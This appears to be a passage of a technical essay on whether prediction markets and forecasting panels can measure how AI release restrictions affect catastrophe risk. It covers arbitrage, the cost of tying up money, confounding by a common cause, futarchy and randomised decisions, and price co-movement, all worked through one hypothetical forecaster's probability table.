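Exchanges tend to list questions that are easy to settle. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, rated contracts about Africa and Latin America from 0 to 4 on how clearly an outsider could word and resolve them. Sports and elections averaged nearly 4, foreign policy 1.36, and security and conflict 0.67. Kalshi, Polymarket and similar exchanges had listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament and four directly on the civil war in Sudan. However, among 131 political events and conflicts, the link between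 clarity and listing narrowly missed the standard of evidence that Adegbenro had set in advance. C should be fairly easy to list, since judges can look up one number on one day. X is more like a conflict, because judges would have to decide whether a disaster would have happened without an AI system.

### Do separate markets agree with one another?

On an exchange with separate markets, prices become coherent mainly through arbitrage. An arbitrageur makes a Dutch book against the market by buying a set of bets that costs less than it is certain to pay, and these purchases push the prices back toward coherence. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated how much traders earned this way on Polymarket in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025.

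| Prices that conflicted | Estimated profit |
| --- | --- |
| "Yes" and "no" on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Several exclusive outcomes in one market | $29.0 million |
| Two linked markets | $0.095 million |

The estimated profit totaled about $40 million, of which linked markets supplied roughly 0.24 percent. This share does not show that linked markets were nearly coherent, because the search for links was narrow. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for pairs in which a result in one market settles a result in the other, as a candidate's margin of victory settles who won. They compared only markets on the same topic with the same closing date, and left out weaker links, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency. Of more than 46,000 pairs about the 2024 US election, they confirmed 13 by hand. The profit estimate is also rough because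 it treats one user's purchases within about an hour as a single operation, though prices may have moved between purchases.

Basketball gives a cleaner test, because every game has the same linked markets and settles within hours. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a bet on that margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked offers to buy and sell every few seconds during 173 games in February and March 2026. They found 290 times when win and margin prices conflicted enough to guarantee a profit, compared with seven within a single market. The typical conflict between markets lasted 16 seconds and returned about 1 percent. In three-quarters of these cases, a trader could buy only about 15 contracts on average, for a profit of perhaps 15 cents. Prices were therefore close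 to coherent, and traders had little reason to correct the few conflicts.

Prices on different exchanges agree less well. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched 102,275 events outside sport across ten exchanges and found that about 6 percent had an equivalent or logically related market elsewhere. Even in the most actively traded of these markets, prices were typically 2 to 4 percent away from agreement after trading costs. Some pairs offered a guaranteed profit almost the whole time both markets were open. To collect it, a trader has to hold both bets until the event settles, because a "yes" on one exchange does not cancel a "no" on the other.

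Some prices appear to conflict only because the markets are worded differently. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. The language model that Gebele and Matthes used to match the markets missed this difference, and so did the person who checked its work.

These studies test only logical links, and C, O and X are not logically linked. An arbitrageur who saw only their three prices would have nothing to correct, even if traders badly misjudged how the events are related. The prices could conflict only if exchanges also listed combinations, called-off bets or nested questions, such as a restriction by 2028 and a restriction by 2030.

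### Why gaps would last on long-run AI questions

Even if exchanges listed such questions, trading costs alone would let many contradictory prices persist. In the earlier example, a called-off bet was priced at 0.30 when the other prices implied 0.25, so an opponent could lock in a profit of 0.025 per bet on O. At Kalshi's average spread on single events, a buyer pays about 0.026 more than the midpoint, which already uses up that profit, and the plan needs two more trades. Kalshi also charges a fee of about 1 percent on each trade.

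Thin trading makes the reward small in any case. If Fay is right that P(X|O) is 0.30, she can expect to earn about 0.003b, or $15, from her trade in a market with a $10,000 subsidy. She has to put $331 at risk, possibly until the end of 2035. For the trade to be worthwhile, she would have to enjoy forecasting, or the sponsor would have to pay much more.

Tied-up money has a larger effect than it may seem. Suppose that everyone agrees on Ana's 0.205 for X, wants a return of 4 percent a year, and earns no interest on money that the exchange holds for nine years. At 4 percent, $1 grows to $1.42 in that time. A buyer will then pay no more than

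0.205 / 1.42 = 0.144.

Someone who bets against X at price p puts up 1 − p and receives $1 if there is no catastrophe, which has a probability of 0.795. They need 0.795 / (1 − p) to be at least 1.42, so p must be at least 0.44. Any price between 14 and 44 cents could therefore last, because nobody would find it worthwhile to move it, even though everyone knows the right price is 20.5 cents. Interest on the money held would remove most of this range. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports a related effect in actual prices, where contracts on almost certain outcomes sold at a discount that depended on how long holders still had to wait for payment.

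Differences between exchanges' rules add a risk that an arbitrageur cannot remove. Suppose one exchange counts any government order against an AI model as a restriction, while another counts only orders that come before release. A trader buys "no" on the first and "yes" on the second because the two together cost 95 cents. Then the government issues an order like the one of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from models that Anthropic had already released. The first exchange settles its contract as "yes" and the second settles its contract as "no", so the trader loses both bets.

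### Money after a catastrophe

A bet on catastrophe pays out only in a world where the catastrophe has happened, and a dollar may be worth less there. Shops may have little to sell, the exchange may have failed, or the winner may be dead. Let P be the true probability of the catastrophe and m the value of a dollar afterwards, relative to a dollar without a catastrophe. A person who buys at price p gains 1 − p if it happens and loses p if it doesn't. The bet is fair to that person when

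P × m × (1 − p) = (1 − P) × p,

which gives

p = Pm / (Pm + 1 − P).

If the true probability is 10 percent and money is worth half as much after the catastrophe, the price is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3 percent. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and halving the value of the payoff makes them 1 to 18. Money would be worth nothing after human extinction, so m is zero and the price would be zero at any probability.

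The distortion can also go the other way. People who expect a disaster to make them poor may value a dollar more afterwards, and buy the bet as insurance. If a dollar were worth twice as much to them after the disaster, a bet on a 10 percent risk would sell for about 18 percent. X needs only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which would leave most traders almost as well off as before, so changes in the value of money should barely distort its price. For a bet on the death of a tenth of humanity, it is uncertain whether the price would be too high or too low.

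Coherence tests cannot detect this problem. Suppose every trader holds Ana's beliefs and m is one half. The price of each row with a catastrophe is then half its probability, before the program rescales the eight prices to add up to 1. The rescaled prices form another joint distribution, so they all fit together.

| | Ana's belief | Market price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(O) | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| P(X) | 0.205 | 0.114 |
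| P(X given O) | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| P(X given not O) | 0.160 | 0.087 |

Even the price of a restriction is slightly too low, because restrictions and catastrophes tend to occur together in Ana's table. The difference between the probabilities of catastrophe with and without a restriction shrinks from 0.09 in her beliefs to 0.056 in the prices. But the odds of catastrophe are 1.75 times as high with a restriction as without one in both her beliefs and the prices, because the distortion halves both odds. A reader who doesn't know m could therefore still learn from the prices how strongly traders link O and X, provided that a catastrophe reduces the value of money by the same proportion whether or not a restriction came first.

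## Does a conditional probability say what a policy would do?

The prices in Ana's table, 0.25 for a catastrophe if a government restricts a release and 0.16 if none does, don't show that restrictions are dangerous. P(X|O) is the probability of a catastrophe for someone who learns that a restriction has happened. An official deciding whether to bring one about needs a different probability, which statisticians write as P(X|do(O)). It is the probability of a catastrophe if, for example, a lottery imposed the restriction, whatever governments would otherwise have done. The restriction would have its usual consequences, but it would not be evidence about the conditions that lead governments to act.

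### A common cause

Suppose Ana's eight probabilities come from her beliefs about a fourth event, rapid AI progress over the next few years (R). She gives R a probability of 0.5 and expects the following.

| | Rapid progress | Slower progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of concentration | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a restriction | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of catastrophe with a restriction | 0.30 | 0.05 |
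| Chance of catastrophe without one | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Rapid progress is a common cause of the other three events. Ana thinks it favors the few companies able to pay for ever more chips, alarms governments into acting, and makes AI more dangerous. Restrictions reduce the risk whether or not progress is rapid. Concentration has no effect on the risk and is connected to restrictions only through rapid progress.

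These numbers reproduce her original table. The probability of C, O and X together is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.096 with rapid progress and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.002 with slower progress, for a total of 0.098. The other rows work the same way.

| C | O | X | With rapid progress | With slower progress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.096 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
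| yes | yes | no | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.262 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| yes | no | no | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| no | yes | no | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| no | no | yes | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| no | no | no | 0.012 | 0.216 | 0.228 |

News of a restriction would be strong evidence of rapid progress, raising Ana's probability for R from 0.5 to 0.8. News that no government had acted would lower it to 0.2. Hence

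P(X|O) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

P(X|not O) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16.

A lottery would tell her nothing about AI progress, so R would stay at 0.5:

P(X|do(O)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

P(X|do(not O)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25.

Imposing a restriction therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points. The conditional probabilities make restrictions look harmful because governments mostly impose them in dangerous futures. In the futures where they do, the risk is 0.25, but without the restrictions it would have been 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34.

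In Ana's model, concentration is only a sign of rapid progress, so breaking up the largest owners of compute would leave the risk at 0.205. The link with rapid progress makes concentration look harmful too, since P(X|C) is 0.243 and P(X|not C) is 0.148.

Nothing in the original table shows that Ana's explanation is right. Another forecaster could accept all eight numbers but believe that there is no common cause, that concentration makes restrictions more likely, and that concentration and restrictions each make catastrophe more likely. If they were right, imposing a restriction would raise the risk of catastrophe from 0.169 to 0.240. The two forecasters would agree on every price in a combinatorial market for C, O and X but give a government opposite advice.

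The table does limit how large the effect of a restriction could be. A restriction happens anyway in half of the futures. The lottery changes nothing in those, so O and X still occur together with probability 0.125. In the other half, an imposed restriction might always lead to catastrophe or never do so, so P(X|do(O)) must lie between 0.125 and 0.625. By the same reasoning, P(X|do(not O)) lies between 0.08 and 0.58. A restriction could therefore lower the risk by as much as 0.455 or raise it by as much as 0.545. For any table of this kind, the range of possible effects is exactly 1 wide and includes zero, so a joint distribution of a policy and an outcome never determines even the direction of the policy's effect without some assumption about causes.

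### Reverse causation and selection

Two events can also be correlated because the supposed effect is really the cause. In Ana's table, concentration has a probability of 0.72 if there is a restriction and 0.48 if there isn't. Restrictions might drive out smaller companies, or governments might act more readily when they have only a few companies to supervise. C and O both cover the years to the end of 2030, so the table doesn't show which comes first. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) gives the example of a useless climate treaty that voters demand only after rising emissions have frightened them. A market would correctly forecast higher emissions if the treaty became law.

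X avoids this problem by starting after O ends, but O and X can still have a common cause. Dynomight imagines a bet on a company's share price in two years if it fires its chief executive this month. If a new owner hates the chief executive enough to wreck the company out of spite, the firing predicts a lower share price even if the chief executive is terrible. A restriction on AI could likewise be a sign that a government is alarmed, and an alarmed government might also rush to build its own military AI.

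Selection occurs when forecasts count only for cases that someone has picked for their quality. Suppose half of all new AI models are safe, with a 2 percent chance of causing a serious incident if released, and half are dangerous, with a 20 percent chance. Testers block nine in ten of the dangerous models and one in ten of the safe ones. An exchange takes bets on whether each model will cause an incident, and refunds them if the testers block it. The released models have an average risk of 3.8 percent, so a market price of 3.8 percent would be perfectly calibrated. A minister who concluded from this price that testing was unnecessary would be badly wrong, because the average risk would be 18 percent for the blocked models if they were released, and 11 percent across all models.

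### Hanson's proposal and the objection to it

In April 1996, Hanson first proposed using conditional markets to make decisions, according to his Overcoming Bias blog post *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls the idea futarchy when it is applied to government. Voters choose a measure of national welfare, and the government adopts the policies that traders expect to increase it. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, compare the market price of a bet on war if the United States moves troops with the price if it doesn't. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) still describes such conditional probabilities as "exactly what a decision maker needs", in that case for judging whether the Democrats would do better with or without a candidate named Platner.

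Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, showed that a market can mislead a government even if every trader knows everything relevant. In the example, American voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would affect the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states:

| States | Kim Jong-Un | Election winner | Nuclear attack |
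| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | stays in power | Clinton | yes |
| 1 | stays in power | Clinton | no |
| 1 | stays in power | Bush | yes |
| 1 | stays in power | Bush | no |
| 1 | loses power | Clinton | no |
| 2 | loses power | Bush | no |

The election has no effect on whether an attack happens, so the risk is 2/7 whoever wins. But an attack happens in one of the three possible states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins. Traders will price the risk at 1/3 with Clinton and 1/4 with Bush, and voters who follow the market will choose Bush even though electing him doesn't lower the risk. Kim's survival is the common cause, as rapid progress is in Ana's model.

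In 2025 Dynomight restated the objection and added a proof that no payout rule can solve the problem if the exchange refunds every bet whenever the final price falls below some threshold. Suppose a government will restrict a release only if a market gives the restriction at least an 80 percent chance of working. Fay and another trader, Gus, both think the price has an even chance of ending that high, and that the restriction would then work 90 percent of the time. If the price ended lower, Fay thinks the restriction would work 70 percent of the time, and Gus thinks 10 percent. Their overall estimates of the chance that it would work are therefore 80 and 50 percent. But because they disagree only about cases in which the exchange refunds their bets, any contract is worth the same to both. They will make the same bids, and no price can show which of them is right or even that they disagree.

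The proof is sound, but it covers only markets that always refund bets below the threshold. Defenders of conditional markets have proposed several ways around the problem, and the table applies them to Ana's model. If nobody yet knows how fast AI will progress, the right answers in that model are 0.175 with a restriction and 0.25 without one.

| Method | Risk with a restriction | Risk without one |
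| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conditional prices | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Traders know that progress is rapid | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Traders know that progress is slower | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A coin makes 5 percent of decisions, and bets count in all cases | 0.246 | 0.165 |
| Bets count only when a coin decides | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Adjustment for R | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Adjustment for a question that matches R 80 percent of the time | 0.230 | 0.184 |

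### Better-informed traders and later prices

Hanson accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* attributes the difference to decisions that rest on information missing from the market price. Its remedy is to let people with the decision-maker's information trade, and to announce clearly when the decision will be made. This works in Ana's model. Once traders know how fast AI is progressing, they learn nothing more about the danger from a government's decision to restrict a release, and the prices correctly favor a restriction at either speed.

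In the same post's example, a board knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Market prices can then favor keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss. Hanson varied the correlation between the two values and found that such reversals were rare. This offers little reassurance about AI, because governments restrict releases when they think the danger is high, the pattern that produces a reversal in Ana's model. Officials may also rely on classified evidence that they cannot publish or trade on.

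*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a play-money market on Manifold that tested the importance of timing. Bolton Bailey built it from one of Dynomight's thought experiments. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The organizer then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

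Traders first bid coin B up to about 90 percent, though it was slightly less likely than coin A to land heads. They did so because they would get their money back if it turned out to be the bad kind. That early price was badly misleading as a probability. By the close, the price was right, and using it to choose a coin would produce heads about 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always choosing coin A. The experiment is evidence against treating early conditional prices as probabilities, but not against using closing prices to make the decision.

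Dynomight's second version removes the safe moment. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Either event is equally likely to come first, so if traders expect coin B to win whenever trading ends early, its fair price p satisfies

0.5 × (0.59 − p) + 0.5 × 0.59 × (1 − p) = 0,

which gives 0.74. If coin A had a 70 percent chance of landing heads, the organizer could still end up flipping coin B, which has only a 59 percent chance.

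In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that the prices are biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes opening a new market just before each time someone could decide, and adding "wait" as an option.

A contract on O and X has the sequence that Hanson warns against, because governments can act on any day until the end of 2030, using evidence that nobody has yet. Today's price for P(X|O) is therefore weak evidence of what a restriction would do, even if Hanson is right about well-designed decision markets. To follow his advice, a government would have to announce each decision about a release in advance and open a market on it.

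### Making some decisions at random

Even when the closing price determines the decision, traders may gain by lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. Current market prices put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing for correcting the price of solar. If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to be paid for the accurate correction to solar, and the false claim about wind is not scored.

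Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reward honest forecasts for every action only if every action has some chance of happening. The reasoning resembles Dynomight's, since two forecasters who disagree only about an action that will never happen will earn the same. Randomisation restores the incentive if the market divides each score by the probability of the action taken. A forecast about an action with a 1 percent chance then counts 100 times as much if that action is taken. On average, forecasters earn what they would if someone could test every action. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they don't need to know the probabilities as long as they trust that none is zero.

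Randomisation means the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make payments volatile and expose the sponsor to large losses. If an action has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, a sponsor who would otherwise risk $10,000 might have to pay $1 million. Decision-makers may be able to do without randomisation in practice. In the simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning for Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most of the computer traders learned to make similar reports whether or not the decision was partly random, although one learned to understate its forecasts selectively. Human traders with money at stake might learn to misreport profitably faster than these computer traders did.

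Dynomight suggests a simpler scheme. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the exchange refunds all bets and the decision-maker does whatever seems best, using the market prices as a guide. On 20, a coin flip determines the policy and the bets count. Traders are then forecasting the result of a randomised trial, so their prices estimate the policy's causal effect. Bets must count only when a coin flip determines the policy. If coin flips determined 5 percent of decisions but bets counted in every case, the prices in Ana's model would barely change. Restrictions would still look harmful unless coin flips determined more than half of all decisions.

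*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* takes the idea further by proposing to refund bets 99.9 percent of the time and decide at random the rest of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges actions by conditional probabilities.) Traders would need rewards 1,000 times as large. The post argues that this needn't cost much more, because an insurer could charge slightly over $10,000 to cover a $10 million subsidy that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid out. Commenters objected that traders' money would still be tied up, and that anyone who wanted to sway the decision could place huge bets and nearly always get the money back. Honest traders could bet as heavily against them only if they had as much capital.

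Hanson's less disruptive alternative is to reject at random about 5 percent of the changes that a government would otherwise adopt. As a commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out, the bets would probably have to depend on whether a change was randomly rejected. In Ana's model, traders would then put the risk at 0.25 when a planned restriction goes ahead and 0.34 when it is randomly rejected. The difference of 0.09 is the true effect of the restrictions that governments want, which may be more useful than the effect of an average restriction.

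But cancelling a restriction means releasing a model that a government thinks is dangerous. It would be safer to restrict a few randomly chosen releases that the government would have allowed. Ana's prices for those cases would be 0.10 with a restriction and 0.16 without one, and a mistake would delay a company's release. Either scheme needs a government's cooperation, since no exchange can commit the EU to making decisions at random.

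A government that only wants advice can avoid randomisation. Chen and colleagues show how to pay a single expert so that recommending the best action is in the expert's interest. But the government learns less this way. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that, when reports determine the decision, such payments can truthfully elicit only how good the recommended action is expected to be. An expert could therefore recommend a restriction without revealing how dangerous it would be to do nothing.

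### Adding the common cause to the market

A combinatorial market that also included R could supply the right answer without any dice. Traders would set prices for R and for catastrophe under each combination of R and O, and anyone could then calculate

P(X|do(O)) = P(R) × P(X|R, O) + P(not R) × P(X|not R, O) = 0.175.

The formula differs from the one for P(X|O) only in its weights, which are the probabilities of R before anyone hears about a restriction. Anders_H gives the same formula for the North Korean example, where it yields the correct 2/7, but doubts that it is practical. Every extra common cause multiplies the number of prices needed, and traders may disagree about what the common causes are or change their minds while the market is open.

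A single combinatorial market makes the number of prices more manageable, but someone still has to choose the right questions. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends one market with a contract for each combination of decision and outcome, mainly so that traders can withdraw profits before the decision. The prices of catastrophe in that market would still be 0.25 and 0.16, because its contracts leave out R.

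Adjusting for the wrong event doesn't help much either. If Ana's market adjusted for concentration instead of R, it would give 0.240 and 0.169. Adjusting for a question that matches R four times out of five would also leave restrictions looking harmful. Even with a question that matches R nine times out of ten, restrictions would appear to have almost no effect, at 0.210 against 0.208. "Rapid AI progress" is hard to define, so errors of this size are likely.

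The adjustment must also leave out anything the policy changes. If a restriction in 2027 made AI safer by slowing progress up to 2030, a market that held progress up to 2030 fixed would miss that benefit. R therefore has to describe progress before the decision.

### What to ask a panel

The same distinction applies to panels that forecast under scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts of catastrophe for 2100 were 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. The difference shows how much the estimated risk should change when we learn how fast AI is progressing, not how much safer the world would be if a government slowed AI down. Experts may associate slow progress with technical obstacles or cautious companies, and a cap on computing power wouldn't create either.

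The scenario forecasts also include whatever governments would do in response. Ana's risk under rapid progress is 0.32, because she expects a restriction in 80 percent of those futures. Without restrictions it would be 0.40. A reader who took the panel's 10 percent as the risk of rapid progress without regulation could similarly underestimate that risk.

A panel that already uses scenarios is close to being able to estimate the effect of oversight. Each member would need to say how likely each scenario is and forecast X in each one, first with a restriction and then without. With two scenarios, that means one probability and four forecasts. The organizer should also ask members what else could make both a restriction and a catastrophe more likely, such as a military crisis or an earlier accident. With three yes-or-no common causes, each member would need to give 16 forecasts of X.

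Asking about the intervention directly is quicker. An organizer could ask, "Suppose a random draw, unconnected with events in AI, commits the EU to restricting the first release of an AI system in 2028. What is the probability of X?" A matching question would suppose that the draw prevents the US, the UK and the EU from restricting any release until the end of 2030. Forecasters should assume that companies respond as they would to an ordinary restriction, because a company might fight an order it knew was arbitrary.

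The organizer can check these answers against the panel's other forecasts. Given the limits derived earlier, someone with Ana's joint distribution who put P(X|do(O)) below 0.125 would contradict themselves. Someone who gave 0.25 for both P(X|O) and P(X|do(O)) might believe that restrictions are not evidence about the danger, or might not have noticed that the questions differ. A follow-up question about the pace of AI progress would help the organizer tell which.

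People's answers to such questions are only partly consistent. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a study in which Ambuehl and Huang asked people for every do(O)-type probability over a set of variables, then tested whether a weighted average of causal diagrams could explain the answers. The diagrams explained some of the variation but left a substantial part unexplained. It is therefore worth asking for the probability both directly and through the common causes, and showing forecasters any gap between the two results.

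Separating the two policies also helps if governments act on what the panel publishes. Suppose a government will restrict a release if and only if the published risk is above 0.20. In Ana's model, publishing 0.25 would trigger a restriction and lower the risk to 0.175, while publishing 0.175 would leave the risk at 0.25, so no single number can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts for this problem. The panel can publish 0.175 with a restriction and 0.25 without one, and both remain correct whatever the government does, although events can test only the forecast for the policy it chooses.

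## Do prices that move together reveal a mechanism?

Few exchanges list called-off bets or combinations, so an analyst studying how O and X are related may have only a separate price history for each event. If the two prices rise and fall together, that does not by itself show that restrictions make catastrophe more likely.

Prices that move together may have correlated levels, so that both tend to be high in the same weeks, or correlated changes, so that both tend to rise on the same days. Neither correlation is the same as dependence between the outcomes. Two prices that each climb slowly over a year for unrelated reasons have strongly correlated levels, even if their daily changes are uncorrelated.

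*EventConnector* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built a network of Polymarket questions by linking any two whose price levels had a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 in at least one seven-day window. Its leading example of a hidden connection is between whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $3,700 in July and whether Elon Musk would speak at a Bitcoin conference. Programs forecast prices with about 7 percent less error when they were trained on questions chosen partly through the network than when the questions were chosen by the best comparable method.

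But the links are poor evidence of a mechanism. Even if each day's price were an independent random draw, about 8 percent of seven-day windows would pass the 0.7 test. Over thirteen separate weeks, two unrelated questions would have about a two-in-three chance of a link, and real prices would pass more often because they drift. Lei and colleagues also used Granger tests, which check whether one market's past prices help predict another's. A market that reacts faster to the same news would pass that test without affecting the slower one.

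Price changes are a stricter test. In *Agentic AI for Clustering and Relationship Discovery in Prediction Markets* (2025, updated October 2026), Capponi, Gliozzo and Zhu had a language model read the rules of Kalshi contracts and propose related pairs without seeing any prices. For example, it paired a contract on whether Congress would impeach and remove President Trump with one on whether he would leave office early. The correlation between price changes was only 0.02 to 0.07 higher for the proposed pairs than for similar pairs the model had not linked. Of the 5,667 proposed links, only 301 to 692 had enough trades to test, depending on the time interval. Even a real connection can therefore be hard to see in prices.

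### The link between price changes and outcomes

Under strict conditions, price changes do measure how outcomes depend on each other. Let o₀ and x₀ be today's prices of O and X, and let Δoₜ and Δxₜ be their changes in period t. Each price ends at 1 if its event happens and at 0 if it doesn't, so the changes add up to the outcome minus today's price. Multiplying the two totals gives

(O − o₀)(X − x₀) = Σₛ Σₜ Δoₛ Δxₜ.

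Suppose both prices are unbiased forecasts based on the same information. Nobody can then predict the next change in either price, even from past changes in the other. When s and t differ, the later change averages zero whatever the earlier one was, so those products drop out on average. Only the products from the same period remain:

E[Σₜ Δoₜ Δxₜ] = P(O and X) − P(O)P(X) = 0.125 − 0.1025 = 0.0225.

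The right-hand side is the covariance of the outcomes, the same difference that appears in the formula for their correlation. By the same argument, the squared changes in the price of O alone should add up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses this one-question version to test whether people update their beliefs correctly, and an analyst can apply it across many markets to check the assumption that prices are unbiased.

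### The same total from opposite movements

The covariance still doesn't show how a restriction would affect the risk of catastrophe. In Ana's common-cause model, rapid progress (R) makes both restrictions and catastrophe more likely, while restrictions themselves lower the risk. Suppose traders first learn how fast AI is progressing and later learn whether a government has restricted a release.

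News of rapid progress raises the price of O from 0.5 to 0.8 and the price of X from 0.205 to 0.32. News of slower progress lowers them to 0.2 and 0.09. Either way, the product of the two changes is 0.3 × 0.115 = 0.0345.

The government's decision then moves the prices in opposite directions. If progress is rapid and a restriction comes, O rises from 0.8 to 1 and X falls from 0.32 to 0.30. If none comes, O falls to 0 and X rises to 0.40. The average product is

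0.8 × (0.2 × −0.02) + 0.2 × (−0.8 × 0.08) = −0.016.

The same calculation for slower progress gives −0.008, so the average over both speeds is −0.012.

| News | Expected product of changes | Expected squared change in O | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast AI is progressing | +0.0345 | 0.09 | +0.383 |
| Whether a government restricts a release | −0.0120 | 0.16 | −0.075 |
| Both | +0.0225 | 0.25 | +0.090 |

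The ratio is what a regression of one price's changes on the other's would estimate, namely how far X moves for a full move in O from 0 to 1. Over the whole history it is 0.09, the difference between P(X|O) and P(X|not O). An analyst with perfect price data would thus recover the misleading conditional probabilities. Only the changes at the government's decision give −0.075, the true effect of a restriction in Ana's model. (The match is exact because the decision is equally uncertain at either speed.)

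This works only because traders already know R when the government decides, so the decision tells them nothing more about the pace of progress.

*Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) divides the covariance of two prices into continuous co-movement and joint jumps on shared news. This separation would not reveal the mechanism, because an AI breakthrough and a government order can both cause a jump.

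### What breaks the link in real data

The 0.0225 is an average over many possible futures, and an analyst sees only one. In Ana's model, the products add up to 0.031 if progress is rapid and a restriction follows, but to −0.030 if progress is rapid and no restriction follows. More frequent prices would let the analyst measure that one future more precisely, but would not reveal the others.

The history may also be incomplete. If the data end before governments decide, they omit the only step that shows the effect of a restriction, and the products in Ana's model add up to 0.0345.

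Slow prices can even reverse the sign of the measured co-movement. Suppose the market on X takes a day to react to news about AI progress but reacts at once to a government's decision. The products of same-day price changes would miss the 0.0345 and average −0.012. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that Kalshi prices during basketball games moved in the right direction after public news, but not far enough. Markets on rare AI events trade far less, so their lags are probably longer. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists things besides beliefs that prediction-market prices reflect, including fees, payment for risk and outdated quotes. A change in any of these can move two prices at once.

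Traders can also make the prices of two unrelated events move together. Someone who loses money on O may have to sell a position in X to raise cash. Others may treat the price of O as information and copy its movements when they trade X. In a combinatorial market, the program adjusts linked prices automatically. If a trader raises O from 0.5 to 0.6, the program raises X from 0.205 to 0.214. It calculates this change from the link already in the joint distribution, so the co-movement reflects only what earlier traders believed.

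Bets that carry no information can have lasting effects on prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly moved prices up or down by five percentage points in 817 markets on Manifold, with some markets left alone for comparison. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible after 60 days, especially in markets with few traders. A similar experiment could move only the price of O and watch the price of X. If the price of X responded, that would show that traders in X follow the price of O, but not whether restrictions affect catastrophe, because the bets don't change what governments do.

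An outsider usually can't tell which bets are informed. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey, 2026) analyzes when prices and trading volumes reveal a single outcome. If the mix of informed traders, uninformed traders and manipulators is unknown, the same history of prices and volumes can fit both "yes" and "no". Inferring a link between two outcomes requires assumptions about the mix of traders in both markets.

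### Deadlines that pull prices down together

Most contracts pay out if an event happens by a certain date. As the date approaches and the event hasn't happened, the price falls even without news that makes the event less likely, so two unrelated contracts with the same deadline fall together.

Suppose two unrelated events each have a 0.5 chance of happening by the same date, and that each event's daily chance stays constant until it happens. If neither happens, both prices fall to 0.29 halfway to the deadline and to 0 at the deadline. If an analyst splits this period into ten equal intervals, multiplies the two price changes in each interval and adds the products, the total is 0.026. This is more than the 0.0225 for O and X, although the true covariance is zero. If one event did happen, its price would jump to 1 while the other fell, and across all possible histories these negative products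 would cancel the positive ones. But histories in which neither event happens are common. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that 74 percent of the yes-or-no markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026 ended in "no".

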